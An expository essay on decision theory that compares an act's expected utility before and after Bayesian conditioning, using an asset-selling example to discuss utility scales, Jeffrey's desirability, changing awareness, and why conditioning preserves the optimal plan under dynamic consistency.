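# Comparing expected utilities before and after updating, and what the comparison means for choice

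## Expected utility before and after new information

The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Decision theorists use it to rank the acts open to an agent who is uncertain of their outcomes. The orthodox rule is that she should choose an act with the highest expected utility.

Since probabilities are the weights in that average, an act's expected utility usually changes when the agent learns something. The act's *prior expected utility* uses her probabilities from before the information arrived, and its *posterior expected utility* uses her probabilities after she has taken the information into account. Decision theorists and game theorists have disagreed about whether the difference between the two should ever affect her choice.

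An agent owns an asset that is either good or bad, and she thinks the two are equally likely. A good asset is worth 100 to her and a bad one is worth 0. She can hold it or sell it for 40. Before choosing, she reads a report that is favourable with probability 0.8 if the asset is good and 0.2 if it is bad. The report affects neither the asset nor the buyer's offer.

### Acts, states and utilities

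Philosophers usually describe such a decision with three sorts of item, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces through a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. *Acts* are the things the agent can do, here holding or selling. *States* are the features of the world outside her control that affect the result: the asset is good, or it is bad. *Outcomes* are what she ends up with once she has acted and the state is settled, which in the example means a good asset, a worthless one or the proceeds of the sale. In the version that Leonard Savage published in 1954, the expected utility of an act *a* is

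EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

where P(s) is the probability of state *s*, u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome that act *a* has in that state, and Σₛ is an instruction to add up over all the states. For holding, this gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. Selling brings 40 in both states, so its expected utility is 40. With no report to read, she should hold.

The probabilities in the formula are usually the agent's degrees of confidence. P(good) = 0.5 means that she is equally confident that the asset is good and that it is bad. Her degrees of confidence over all the possibilities have to sum to one.

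Utility is not the same as money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that paying 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 can make sense for a rich man but not for a pauper, since each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many. The 100, 40 and 0 in the example are therefore utilities, numbers for how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, suggested a way to find such numbers using lotteries. We set the utility of the best outcome, getting the good asset, at 100 and that of the worst, getting the worthless one, at 0. If the agent is indifferent between the sale and a lottery that gives her the good asset with probability 0.4 and the worthless one otherwise, the sale has utility 40.

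The order of the outcomes alone does not determine whether she should hold or sell. If the sale had utility 60 instead of 40, the outcomes would keep the same order, but selling would beat holding, which has an expected utility of 50. The choice depends on the relative distances between utilities, but not on the zero point or the size of the unit. If we double every utility in the example and add ten, the outcomes have utilities of 210, 90 and 10. Holding then has an expected utility of 110 and selling 90, so she should still hold. Multiplying every utility by a positive number and then adding a constant never changes the order of the acts. The figure 50 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other figures on the same scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that an option has no absolute utility unless one brings in further assumptions.

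The figure of 50 is also not a forecast, since the asset will turn out to be worth either 100 or 0. Titelbaum gives a similar case in a textbook chapter on decision theory. Someone can buy shares just before a company announces its earnings. The shares will sell at $100 after a good announcement and $10 after a bad one, so a buyer who is 40% confident of a good one should value each share at $46. Once she hears the announcement, her valuation must change to either $100 or $10.

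### Conditioning on the report

The report in the asset example is less decisive than an earnings announcement, since it is sometimes favourable for a bad asset and unfavourable for a good one. We can work out what the agent should believe after reading it from the probabilities of the four combinations of asset and report. The asset is good with probability 0.5, and a good asset gets a favourable report with probability 0.8, so the probability of a good asset with a favourable report is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The same method gives the other three probabilities.

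| Asset and report | Before the report | After a favourable report | After an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good asset, favourable report | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Good asset, unfavourable report | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bad asset, favourable report | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bad asset, unfavourable report | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

*Conditioning*, or updating, is the step from the first column of numbers to one of the other two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks it into "Zeroing" and "Rescaling". Suppose the report is favourable. The agent first sets to zero the two possibilities in which it is unfavourable. The remaining two have probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, which sum to only 0.5, so she divides each by 0.5 to bring the total back to one. She is now 80% confident that the asset is good. In symbols, with *e* for the evidence,

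P(s | e) = P(s and e) / P(e)

and the left-hand side reads "the probability of *s* given *e*". The rescaling keeps the proportions among the surviving possibilities as they were. A good asset with a favourable report was four times as probable as a bad asset with a favourable report, and after conditioning it still is.

Putting the new probabilities into the expected-utility formula gives the posterior values. After a favourable report, holding is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. After an unfavourable one, it is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20. Selling is worth 40 either way.

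| | Before the report | After a favourable report | After an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| Sell | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Better act | Hold | Hold | Sell |

The utilities of the outcomes are the same in every column. A good asset is worth 100 to the owner both before and after the report, and only her confidence that she has one changes. This differs from a change of taste, which decision theorists often illustrate with Homer's Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast because he foresees that the sirens' song will change what he wants.

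### The law of total expectation

The prior expected utility of holding is the average of the two posterior ones. Each kind of report has probability 0.5, and 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50.

This holds generally, and mathematicians know it as the law of total expectation. For an act *a* and a set of possible pieces of evidence, exactly one of which will arrive,

EU(a) = Σₑ P(e) · EU(a | e)

An act's expected utility now is the sum, over every possible piece of evidence, of the probability of receiving that evidence times the expected utility the act would have after receiving it. (Each product in this sum is a "branch contribution", a term used in later sections.) To see why, note that EU(a | e) is the sum over states of P(s | e) · u(a, s). Multiplying it by P(e) gives the sum over states of P(s and e) · u(a, s), because P(e) · P(s | e) = P(s and e). For each state *s*, adding up P(s and e) over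 every *e* gives P(s), because this covers all the ways *s* can come about. The total is therefore Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s), which is the prior expected utility.

The average weights the expected utility after each report by the probability of that report. When the two reports are equally likely, this is the same as the plain average. Suppose instead that a bad asset got a favourable report with probability 0.4 rather than 0.2. The probability of a favourable report would then be 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and such a report would raise the agent's confidence that the asset is good only to two thirds. Holding would be worth about 66.7 after a favourable report and 25 after an unfavourable one. The plain average of these values is nearly 46, but the average with weights 0.6 and 0.4 is again 50.

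An agent who updates by conditioning therefore cannot expect, on balance, to revise the value of a fixed act upward or downward. If one possible report would raise the value of holding, another must lower it. If she knew that every possible report would leave that value at 30 or less, she could not now value holding at 50.

The law covers plans as well as single acts. A *plan*, or policy, is a rule that assigns an act to each piece of information the agent might receive. With two acts and two possible reports, there are four plans: always hold, always sell, hold only if the report is favourable, and hold only if it is unfavourable. Their prior expected utilities can be calculated from the four possibilities in the first table. Holding only if the report is favourable brings 100 with probability 0.4 (good asset, favourable report), 0 with probability 0.1 (bad asset, favourable report), and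 40 with probability 0.5 (unfavourable report, so the agent sells). Its expected utility is therefore 40 + 0 + 20 = 60. The expected utility is 50 for always holding, 40 for always selling, and 30 for holding only if the report is unfavourable.

When an agent makes a plan, she considers possible reports before seeing them, and she can do so one at a time. *Deriving conditional expected utility from Pareto efficient* illustrates this with a poker player deciding what to do if his opponent raises. His best reply depends only on the situations in which the opponent would raise, so he weighs each by its probability given a raise. The owner of the asset reasons in the same way when she decides in advance what she will do after an unfavourable report.

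### Levels and rankings

An unfavourable report lowers the agent's expected utility for holding from 50 to 20 and puts selling ahead of holding. The drop is a change in *level*, the expected-utility number itself, while selling's move ahead of holding is a change in *ranking*, the order of the options at one time.

An option's expected utility and its ranking can change independently. A favourable report raises the expected utility of holding by 30 but leaves holding ranked above selling. Selling has the same expected utility in all three columns of the table, yet an unfavourable report makes it the better option. To choose between holding and selling at a given moment, the agent needs only their ranking at that moment.

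*An extended class of utility functions* describes an agent who prefers an even bet on $0 or $100 to a sure $49. If she bets and loses, her expected value drops from $50 to $0. The essay adds a $50 correction if she loses and subtracts $50 if she wins, so her score stays at $50 either way. There is no correction if she takes the sure $49, so the correction depends on her choice. But its average beforehand is zero whichever option she chooses, so it changes none of her decisions.

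For the asset, a simpler correction, the same for both acts, keeps the expected utility of holding constant without changing any choice. Adding 30 to both options after an unfavourable report puts holding at 50 and selling at 70. Subtracting 30 from both after a favourable report puts holding at 50 and selling at 10. Holding is then at 50 before the report and after it, whichever report arrives. She should still sell on bad news and hold on good news, and that plan still has a prior expected utility of 60, the average of 70 and 50.

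After an unfavourable report, the best the agent can do is sell for 40, whereas before it she had an option worth 50. Reading the report and selling has still gained her 20, because without the report she would have kept the asset, which is worth 20 by her present probabilities. Any fault in the asset was there before she read the report. To find out whether learning was a loss, she has to compare what she does with the information and what she would have done without it, using the same probabilities for both. The fall from 50 to 40 uses different probabilities for each figure, so it measures how disappointing the news was.

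Learning can still leave her worse off. With probability 0.1, the asset is good but the report is unfavourable, so she sells for 40 something worth 100 to her. The expected utility of 60 for following the report already includes this possibility, and it exceeds the 50 for holding regardless by 10, which is the value of the report. SIPTA's summer school lecture slides, *Conditional probabilities and the value of information* (2022), use the law of total expectation to show in general that an agent who can choose after seeing free evidence never does worse, on average, than one who must choose before.

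The example leaves two questions open. The first is whether it makes sense to compare 50 with 20. Both are expected utilities of holding, measured on the same scale, so it seems natural to say that holding has become worse by 30. But they rest on different probabilities, and the agent never chooses between holding as she saw it before the report and holding as she sees it now.

The other question is whether a choice should ever depend on such a comparison. Her decision to sell did not, because she compared two posterior figures, 20 and 40, and did not use the earlier 50. Other cases seem less clear. *The Absent-Minded Driver* discusses a puzzle that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997, about a driver who cannot tell two intersections apart or remember whether he has already passed one. He works out the best plan before setting off. At an intersection, he recalculates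 the plan's value, allowing for the chance that he is already at the second, and gets a different number. By that calculation, some other plan seems better, and the puzzle is whether he should switch to it.

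## What it means to compare expected utilities across an update

The asset owner assigns 50 to holding before an unfavourable report and 20 afterwards. One can object to comparing these numbers in two ways. The *strong claim* is that they are not on the same scale. If that is right, someone who concludes that holding has become worse by 30 makes the same mistake as someone who thinks 20 °C is colder than 50 °F because 20 is smaller. The *weak claim* is that the numbers are on the same scale but average over different possibilities, so the difference between them gives her no reason to act.

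The weak claim can be true even if the strong claim is false, so showing that the two numbers share a scale doesn't show that the owner should pay any attention to the fall.

### The argument against a common scale

The argument for the strong claim has three premises.

1. An agent's preferences determine her utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit.
2. Updating gives her a new preference ranking, and her posterior expected utilities represent that new ranking.
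3. Neither ranking determines a zero and a unit that apply to both.

If all three are true, we may rescale the posterior utilities and leave the prior ones alone. Adding 100 to every utility after the unfavourable report makes the expected utility of holding rise from 50 to 120, but it doesn't change the owner's preferences at either time.

Almost everyone accepts that the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, but it is easy to forget about the zero. *Terminology suggestion* recommends "degrees utility" in place of "utils", since "utils" sounds like an amount of stuff that one could add up or double. *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* gives an example in which someone assigns a utility of 0 to no ice cream, 3 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. An even chance of chocolate or nothing has an expected utility of 4, so she prefers it to certain vanilla. If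 we add 4 to both flavours but forget to add it to no ice cream, the gamble gets 6 and vanilla gets 7, so her preference seems to reverse. Adding 4 to all three outcomes gives the gamble 8 and preserves her preference. The same kind of false change can appear across an update if an agent sets her zero differently before and after a report.

An unfavourable report reverses the owner's ranking of acts, and the premise about rankings is true only of that ranking. The report doesn't change her ranking of outcomes or of lotteries with stated chances, so she is still indifferent between the sale and the lottery that fixed its utility at 40.

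This suggests a reply to the strong claim. The owner keeps one utility function over outcomes, so the worthless asset at 0 and the good one at 100 set the zero and the unit both before and after the update, much as the freezing and boiling points of water set the Celsius scale. The owner fits the "classical conditioning" model described in Richard Bradley's *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, in which new information explains every change of preference while fundamental desires stay the same.

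A defender of the strong claim could answer that using 0 and 100 at both times is a stipulation. Whether this matters depends on what utilities are. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) contrasts two views. On the orthodox view, preferences are basic, and utilities and probabilities are mathematically constructed from them. There is then no further fact about how strongly the owner wants a good asset at each time, so the stipulation can't be wrong. On the older view, utilities and probabilities come first and determine what she ought to prefer. There is then a fact about how much she values a good asset, and by hypothesis the report has not changed it. She can use a common scale on either view, though on the orthodox view it is a convention.

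We are also less free to choose the convention than the argument implies, because she already has preferences among plans before the report. Suppose the two reports are equally likely, and someone offers her a contract that adds 10 to her utility after an unfavourable report and subtracts 12 after a favourable one. The contract lowers her expected utility by 1, so she should refuse it. If we doubled every utility in the unfavourable branch, the contract would seem to raise her expected utility by 4. Her attitudes to contracts like this therefore tie the unit in one branch to the unit in the other.

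Preferences among plans do not fix a common zero for the utility scales used after different reports. Adding 30 to the utility of every outcome that can follow an unfavourable report raises the prior expected utility of every plan by 15, which leaves their ranking unchanged. A common zero requires the further judgement that a worthless asset is equally bad whichever report came with it. The owner makes that judgement, but some decision theorists prefer to move the zero anyway.

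### Moving the zero

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965, gives a utility, or "desirability", to every proposition an agent can consider, including propositions about her own acts. The desirability of a proposition measures how good it would be as news. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, writes it as

V(A) = Σ_w V(w) · P(w | A)

where each *w* is a possible world, a complete way things could be. A proposition's desirability is thus the average value of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. Jeffrey also set the desirability of a tautology, such as "the asset is good or it isn't", at zero. Everyone knows a tautology already, so it is neither good news nor bad.

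Suppose the agent now learns *E*. If the worlds keep their values, the desirability of *A* becomes V(A and E). The tautology's becomes V(E), since *E* is now certain. To bring the tautology back to zero we have to subtract V(E) from everything:

V_E(A) = V(A and E) − V(E)

In the asset example, this subtraction can make the fall from 50 to 20 disappear. Suppose the owner thinks she is very unlikely to sell, whatever the report. The value of her situation as a whole is then almost equal to the value of holding, which is 50 before the report and 20 after an unfavourable one. Subtracting these values puts holding at 0 both times, while selling rises from −10 to +20.

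The result is different if she thinks she is equally likely to sell or hold. Her situation is then worth 45 before the report and 30 after it, so holding goes from +5 to −10. The table also includes the case where she is nearly sure to sell. In each case, the probability of selling doesn't depend on the report.

| Probability she gives to selling | Holding before | Holding after bad news | Change | Selling minus holding after bad news |
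|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −10 | −15 | 20 |
| Nearly 1 | 10 | −20 | −30 | 20 |

The same bad news thus appears as a fall in expected utility of 0, 15 or 30, depending on what she expected to do. In every row, selling is better by 20 after the news, as it is on the original scale.

Mixing the two scales can lead to contradictions. Schwarz discusses an argument by Orri Stefánsson about the desirability of *A* on the supposition that *A* is true. If the values of worlds stay fixed, this equals the desirability of *A* without the supposition, an assumption known as Invariance. But once we suppose *A*, it is no longer news, so by Jeffrey's convention its desirability should be zero. If both were right, every proposition with positive probability would have desirability zero, which is absurd. Stefánsson concluded that Invariance is false. Schwarz replies that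 the two results belong to different scales, and that we can keep either the values of the worlds or the zero for tautologies. He compares this to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, credits the point to a 1977 paper by Jeffrey, and recommends staying on one scale. That advice seems to conflict with the strong claim, although Schwarz agrees that any zero and unit are conventional.

Schwarz reports that Bradley defends the subtraction with an example in which *A* and *B* are independent and each is worth $5 to you, so having both is worth $10. If you suppose that *B* is already true, you should be willing to pay $5 for *A*, which matches the formula's result of 10 − 5 = 5. Schwarz replies that if we instead ask how happy you would be to learn that *A* is true, on the supposition that *B* is, the natural answer is $10, the value of having both.

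According to *Conditional desirability*, an agent's conditional attitudes are the parts of her present attitudes that come from considering the possibility that the condition holds. They are not the attitudes she would acquire on learning that it holds, so Bradley's measure is not a rule for updating. To apply the measure to the owner after her report, we must also assume that her new attitudes match her earlier conditional ones. That assumption is reasonable for an agent who conditions and keeps her tastes.

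The choice of zero point on the utility scale does not affect what the owner should do, though it can matter under rules that assign zero utility to possibilities in which the agent does not exist.

### Trading probability against utility

In Jeffrey's theory we can change more than the zero and the unit. The mathematician Ethan Bolker and Jeffrey showed that an agent's ranking of propositions may leave her probabilities open as well. If P and V represent her ranking, then so do

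P′(A) = P(A) · (cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

for any numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that satisfy three conditions: *ad* − *bc* is positive, *cV(A)* + *d* is positive for every *A* with positive probability, and *cV* + *d* equals 1 for the tautology. With *c* = 0 the probabilities stay the same and only the zero and unit of V change. With any other *c*, probability and desirability change together.

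Suppose *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.5 for the owner who is nearly sure to hold, starting from her original scale. On the old description, she is 50% confident that the asset is good, and a good asset is worth 100. On the new description, she is 75% confident, and a good asset is worth about 66.7. Holding is still worth 50 (0.75 × 66.7), selling is worth 44.4, and a worthless asset is worth 0. After an unfavourable report, holding falls to 28.6 while selling stays at 44.4. The options have the same order on both descriptions, before and after the report.

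The size of the fall differs between the two descriptions, even relative to holding's original lead over selling. On the old description, holding drops by 30, three times its original lead of 10. On the new one, it drops by 21.4, nearly four times its original lead of 5.6. Changing the zero and the unit cannot change that ratio. If we had only the owner's ranking of propositions, even the statement that holding had fallen by three times its old lead would depend on an arbitrary choice. This supports the strong claim better than the arbitrariness of the zero and unit does.

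However, the ranking leaves this much open only because it contains too little. *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals* (Bradley 1998) extends Jeffrey's theory to preferences about conditional sentences, such as "if the report is unfavourable, I sell". A rational ranking of these determines a unique probability function, and a desirability function that is unique apart from its zero and unit. *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) derives the theories of Savage, Ramsey and Jeffrey as special cases of a common framework, based on preferences over factual and conditional possibilities. A plan is in effect a set of conditionals about what to do. If an owner's ranking includes enough conditionals, it can't fit both a 50% and a 75% probability that her asset is good.

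Vassend (2021), in *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?*, raises a different difficulty. An agent who gets new evidence normally changes her probabilities but not her utilities. Vassend points out that the formal theory also allows the reverse, and argues that nothing outside the theory justifies updating only beliefs.

We can see how this works by rewriting the formula for posterior expected utility. By Bayes' theorem, P(s | e) = P(s) · P(e | s) / P(e), so

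EU(a | e) = Σₛ P(s) · [P(e | s) / P(e)] · u(a, s)

The factor in square brackets can multiply the probability to its left, which is ordinary conditioning, or the utility to its right, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. After an unfavourable report, the factor is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 if the asset is good and 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 if it is bad.

| | Good asset (probability 0.5) | Bad asset (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
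|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 100 × 0.4 = 40 | 0 × 1.6 = 0 | 20 |
| Sell | 40 × 0.4 = 16 | 40 × 1.6 = 64 | 40 |

These are the same posterior values as before, 20 and 40, although the owner still regards the asset as equally likely to be good or bad. The calculation works for every act and every possible report, so we can't tell from her choices which method she used.

After the update, the proceeds of the sale have a utility of 16 for her if the asset is good and 64 if it is bad, even though the proceeds are the same in both cases. An owner who updates in this way no longer has a single utility function over outcomes. The reply to the strong claim relied on her having one, and therefore on the assumption that evidence should change her probabilities.

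That assumption has a fairly natural defence. The owner who conditions will say the asset has a 20% chance of being good, while the other will say 50% even though she has an unfavourable report. Easwaran notes that many philosophers derive the norms of belief from the aim of seeking the truth, and by that standard the second owner is ignoring her evidence. The defence is less persuasive to someone who thinks probabilities are constructed from preferences, because the two owners have the same preferences among the available acts.

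She must not apply both methods at once, because that would count the report twice. Suppose the buyer offers only 15. After an unfavourable report, holding is worth 20, so she should hold. If she multiplied her utilities by 0.4 and 1.6 and also used her new probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, holding would come out at 8 and selling at 20.4, and she would wrongly sell.

### Outcomes the agent had not thought of

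The owner had considered every combination of asset and report beforehand. In *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, Dietrich (2016) studies agents who have not considered every possibility. In one of his examples, a planner chooses a site for a nuclear power plant on an island without thinking of a tsunami. Another planner might think of a tsunami but not distinguish between one from the east and one from the west. Agents can also overlook an outcome entirely or fail to distinguish between two outcomes.

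Dietrich gives six axioms and proves that an agent who satisfies them maximises expected utility at each level of awareness and follows three rules when her awareness changes. She may multiply the utilities of outcomes she still recognises by a positive number and add a constant. She keeps the ratios between the probabilities of events she still recognises. Enough probabilities never change, and Dietrich interprets these as objective risks. In earlier models by David Ahn and Haluk Ergin and by Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, only probabilities had to be revised. In Dietrich's model, utilities must be revised too, and in general no choice of scales avoids this.

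For a single change of awareness, we can always adjust the new scale to match the old one on the outcomes they share, but with several changes we may not be able to match all the scales at once. Suppose that an agent in one situation is aware of outcomes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the step in utility from *a* to *b* equals the step from *c* to *d*. In a second situation she is aware of *c*, *d*, *e* and *f*, and the step from *c* to *d* equals the step from *e* to *f*. In a third she is aware of *e*, *f*, *a* and *b*, and the step from *e* to *f* is twice the step from *a* to *b*. Any two of these situations share only two outcomes, so we can match their scales. But no single scale fits all three, because the first two together imply that the steps from *a* to *b* and from *e* to *f* are equal, while in the third one is twice the other.

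The strong claim is partly true here, since there need not be a single scale for everything the agent has ever valued. The asset owner isn't in that position, but she would be closer to it if her report mentioned a legal debt, attached to some bad assets, that she had never considered. She could still assign 0 to a worthless asset, 100 to a good one and, say, −50 to the debt. But conditioning only removes possibilities and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so it can't give her a probability for the debt. Her old and new expected utilities for holding would share a scale, but the law of total expectation would no longer connect them, because the old average left out the debt.

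### Why the difference is no reason to act

In the original example, with every possibility known beforehand, the 50 and the 20 do share a scale. The weak claim is that this doesn't help the owner decide. The law of total expectation shows what the fall consists of. For an act *a* and evidence *e*,

EU(a) − EU(a | e) = P(not e) · [EU(a | not e) − EU(a | e)]

After an unfavourable report, the expected utility of holding falls by 0.5 × (80 − 20) = 30. The size of the fall depends partly on what holding would have been worth after a favourable report, which she now knows she didn't get.

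The fall in the expected utility of holding and the right choice can each change without the other. Suppose a good asset with a favourable report would have been worth 200 to her. Holding then has a prior expected utility of 0.4 × 200 + 0.1 × 100 = 90, so an unfavourable report lowers it by 70 rather than 30. Selling is still better, by 40 to 20. If we restore the original values and lower the offer to 15, holding still drops from 50 to 20, but now she should hold.

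She can calculate which act is now better from how much each one's expected utility has changed. Holding led selling by 10, then lost 30 while selling lost nothing, so selling now leads by 20. But to know these changes she needs the posterior expected utilities of both acts, and she can compare those directly. She can't tell whether to hold or sell from the fall in holding alone.

Comparing one act's expected utility from before an update with another's from after it can lead to a worse choice. Suppose the report is favourable and the buyer then raises his offer to 60. An owner who compares this with the 50 she first assigned to holding will sell. But holding is worth 80 by her updated probabilities, so she gives up 20 by selling. The scale is the same throughout, and her mistake is to use a valuation of the asset that ignores the report.

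The owner needs a common scale for outcomes mainly to calculate each average, where she has to weigh a small chance of 100 against a large chance of 0. Easwaran starts from utilities and probabilities but aims only to order acts, because he considers the numerical value of each act inessential. The owner can likewise just order her acts each time she chooses.

The weak claim depends on the fact that, in this example, what the owner does after an unfavourable report has no effect on what she would have received after a favourable one. If selling now could change that payoff, she would have to decide whether to count the effect, which neither 20 nor 40 includes.

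## Why conditioning usually leaves the best plan unchanged

Before the asset owner reads the report, her best plan is to hold if the report is favourable and sell if it is not. If the report is unfavourable and she recalculates with her new probabilities, selling still has the higher expected utility. A short proof shows why the two calculations agree and what their agreement depends on.

Count the report as part of the state, so that the example has four states: a good asset with a favourable report, and so on. Write π for a plan and π(e) for the act that it assigns to information *e*. Exactly one piece of information arrives in each state, so we can sort the states into groups according to what the agent learns in them. The plan's prior expected utility is

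EU(π) = Σₑ Σ_{s in e} P(s) · u(π(e), s)

where the inner sum covers the states in which *e* arrives. Since P(s) = P(e) · P(s | e) in each of those states, this is the law of total expectation applied to a plan:

EU(π) = Σₑ P(e) · EU(π(e) | e)

Each term of this sum depends on only one of the plan's instructions, so the agent can find the best plan by maximizing each term separately. Within a term, P(e) is positive and the same for every act, so the term is largest for the act with the highest posterior expected utility.

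### Branch contributions

Each term of the sum is a *branch contribution*, the amount that one branch adds to the plan's prior expected utility. The probability that the asset is good and the report unfavourable is 0.1, so if the owner holds after an unfavourable report, the branch contributes 0.1 × 100 = 10. If she sells, it contributes 0.5 × 40 = 20.

| Report and act | Branch contribution | Posterior expected utility |
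|---|---|---|
| Favourable, hold | 40 | 80 |
| Favourable, sell | 20 | 40 |
| Unfavourable, hold | 10 | 20 |
| Unfavourable, sell | 20 | 40 |

A plan's value is the sum of one contribution from each branch. Holding on good news and selling on bad news is worth 40 + 20 = 60, as before.

We divide the middle column by the probability of the report, 0.5, to get the last column. This doubles every figure, so selling still ranks ahead of holding after bad news. If she had given the report a probability of 0.01, dividing would have multiplied every figure by 100 without changing the order.

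The ranking of the two acts is guaranteed to stay the same only if their figures are divided by the same number. If the owner divided the 10 for holding by 0.2 and the 20 for selling by 0.5, she would get 50 and 40, and she would hold. The utilities of both acts must also be averaged over the same possibilities, so she can't compare a prior expected utility for one with a posterior expected utility for the other.

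The decomposition saves a lot of work when there are more acts. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) describes a shopper who can buy up to three pounds of grapes but is unsure of their quality. The table gives his utilities, with the probability of each quality in brackets.

| Pounds bought | Poor (0.25) | Fair (0.5) | Excellent (0.25) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
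| 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −6 | −2 | 6 | −1 |

Without further information, he should buy one pound. Suppose the grocer lets him taste a grape first, which reveals the quality. He now has 64 plans, since he can pair any of four amounts with each of three qualities. To find the best plan, he only has to choose the amount with the largest number in each column, which is nothing if the grapes are poor, one pound if they are fair and three if they are excellent. That plan is worth 0 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If he waited to plan until he had tasted the grape, he would need only one column.

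The proof doesn't cover information with a prior probability of zero, because conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. Savage observes that it doesn't matter to the person which act he pairs with such information. If the owner thought the report couldn't be a blank page, she could plan to give the asset away in that case, and her plan would still be worth 60. *Inertial Updating* (2023) calls the lack of any restriction on beliefs after such events "a major drawback of the standard model".

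### The four conditions

The proof relies on four conditions, most of which are easy to miss because the asset example satisfies them all.

1. *Act-independent information.* In each state, whether the information arrives does not depend on the agent's plan.
2. *No outside effects.* The act she chooses on receiving the information changes no payoff in states where the information does not arrive.
3. *A single occasion of choice.* Each course of events contains at most one occasion on which she makes this choice.
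4. *Expected-utility valuation.* She values plans by their expected utility, with the same utility function throughout.

We use the first condition when we sort the states into groups. If the owner's plan affected which states produce an unfavourable report, the groups would differ from plan to plan, and so might P(e). This can happen, for instance, if an agent's readiness to press a button affects whether she receives the signal to press it.

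The second condition lets us write the utility in each state as u(π(e), s), which depends on the state and on the plan's instruction for the information that arrives there. The condition fails if, for example, planning to sell after an unfavourable report lowers the owner's utility by 25 when the report is favourable. This reduces the plan's expected utility by 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, from 60 to 47.5, so always holding is better, at 50. After an unfavourable report, her expected utilities are still 20 for holding and 40 for selling, so selling is better by that comparison even though the best plan is to hold. The puzzle called counterfactual mugging has the same structure. An agent who has lost a coin toss must decide whether to pay, and a predictor would have rewarded her for winning only if it expected her to pay after losing.

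The same expression, u(π(e), s), is also correct only if the agent carries out π(e) once. The absent-minded driver can pass two intersections on one trip, and his instruction for "an intersection" applies at both. His payoff then depends on what he does each time, and he can't infer which intersection he has reached from the probability of the trip as a whole.

Adding up the branches requires the fourth condition. Under expected utility, how much an act adds in one branch doesn't depend on what the agent would get in another. Many people's choices violate this in Daniel Ellsberg's urn example, where their preference between betting on black and red depends on what a yellow ball would pay. The utility function must also stay fixed, because the proof uses the same *u* before and after the information arrives. Ulysses, whose tastes change when he hears the sirens, fails this part of the condition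 even if he maximises expected utility at every moment.

The four conditions are sufficient for agreement but not necessary. If selling after bad news had left the owner only 5 worse off in the other branch, the expected loss there would have been 2.5, and selling would still have been the better plan. The second condition would have failed without changing her choice.

Decision theorists often build the first three conditions into their models. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) represent information as a fixed partition of the states, which puts each state in exactly one group. An act in their model assigns one consequence to each state. The agent therefore cannot move a state from one group to another, and only the fourth condition remains open to question.

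### Dynamic consistency

Economists usually express the agreement between plans and later choices as an axiom about preferences. Let fEg be the plan of doing *f* if event *E* occurs and *g* if it doesn't. In the version that Bastianello and his co-authors use, *dynamic consistency* requires that

f is at least as good as g after learning E, if and only if fEg is at least as good as g beforehand.

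In the owner's case, let *E* be an unfavourable report, *f* selling and *g* holding. Before the report arrives, she prefers selling only if it is unfavourable, which is worth 60, to holding regardless, which is worth 50. The axiom therefore requires her to prefer selling once she receives an unfavourable report.

An agent who meets the four conditions and updates by conditioning satisfies the axiom for any *E* with positive probability. The two plans differ only if *E* occurs, so when we subtract one from the other, all the remaining branch contributions cancel:

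EU(fEg) − EU(g) = P(E) · [EU(f | E) − EU(g | E)]

In the example, 60 − 50 = 0.5 × (40 − 20). Since P(E) is positive, the two differences always have the same sign. This is why dynamic consistency comes "for free" under expected utility, as Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) remark in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*.

The cancellation works only for plans that agree outside *E*. Hanany and Klibanoff give the example of someone who spreads a fixed budget over bets on several events. Once one of those events has occurred, she would be better off if she had bet everything on it. That doesn't make her inconsistent, because doing so would have left her with nothing in the other events, which still mattered when she placed her bets.

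The owner cares that her best plan stays best. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, call a decision problem "time consistent" if the same rules are optimal before and after the observation, and they reserve "dynamic consistency" for a condition on the whole ranking. They point out that time inconsistency cannot arise for an agent with a single probability distribution, though it can if she has a set of distributions and judges each rule by the one that is worst for it.

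The connection also runs from dynamic consistency to conditioning. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, formally proved this link, which decision theorists had long relied on. As Kovach (2021) puts it in *Conservative Updating*, an agent who maximises expected utility at each stage updates by conditioning if and only if she satisfies dynamic consistency and a second axiom, *consequentialism*. Consequentialism requires that, once she knows *E*, she is indifferent between acts with the same consequences throughout *E*. The economist Galanis explains that her preferences must not depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or events that did not happen.

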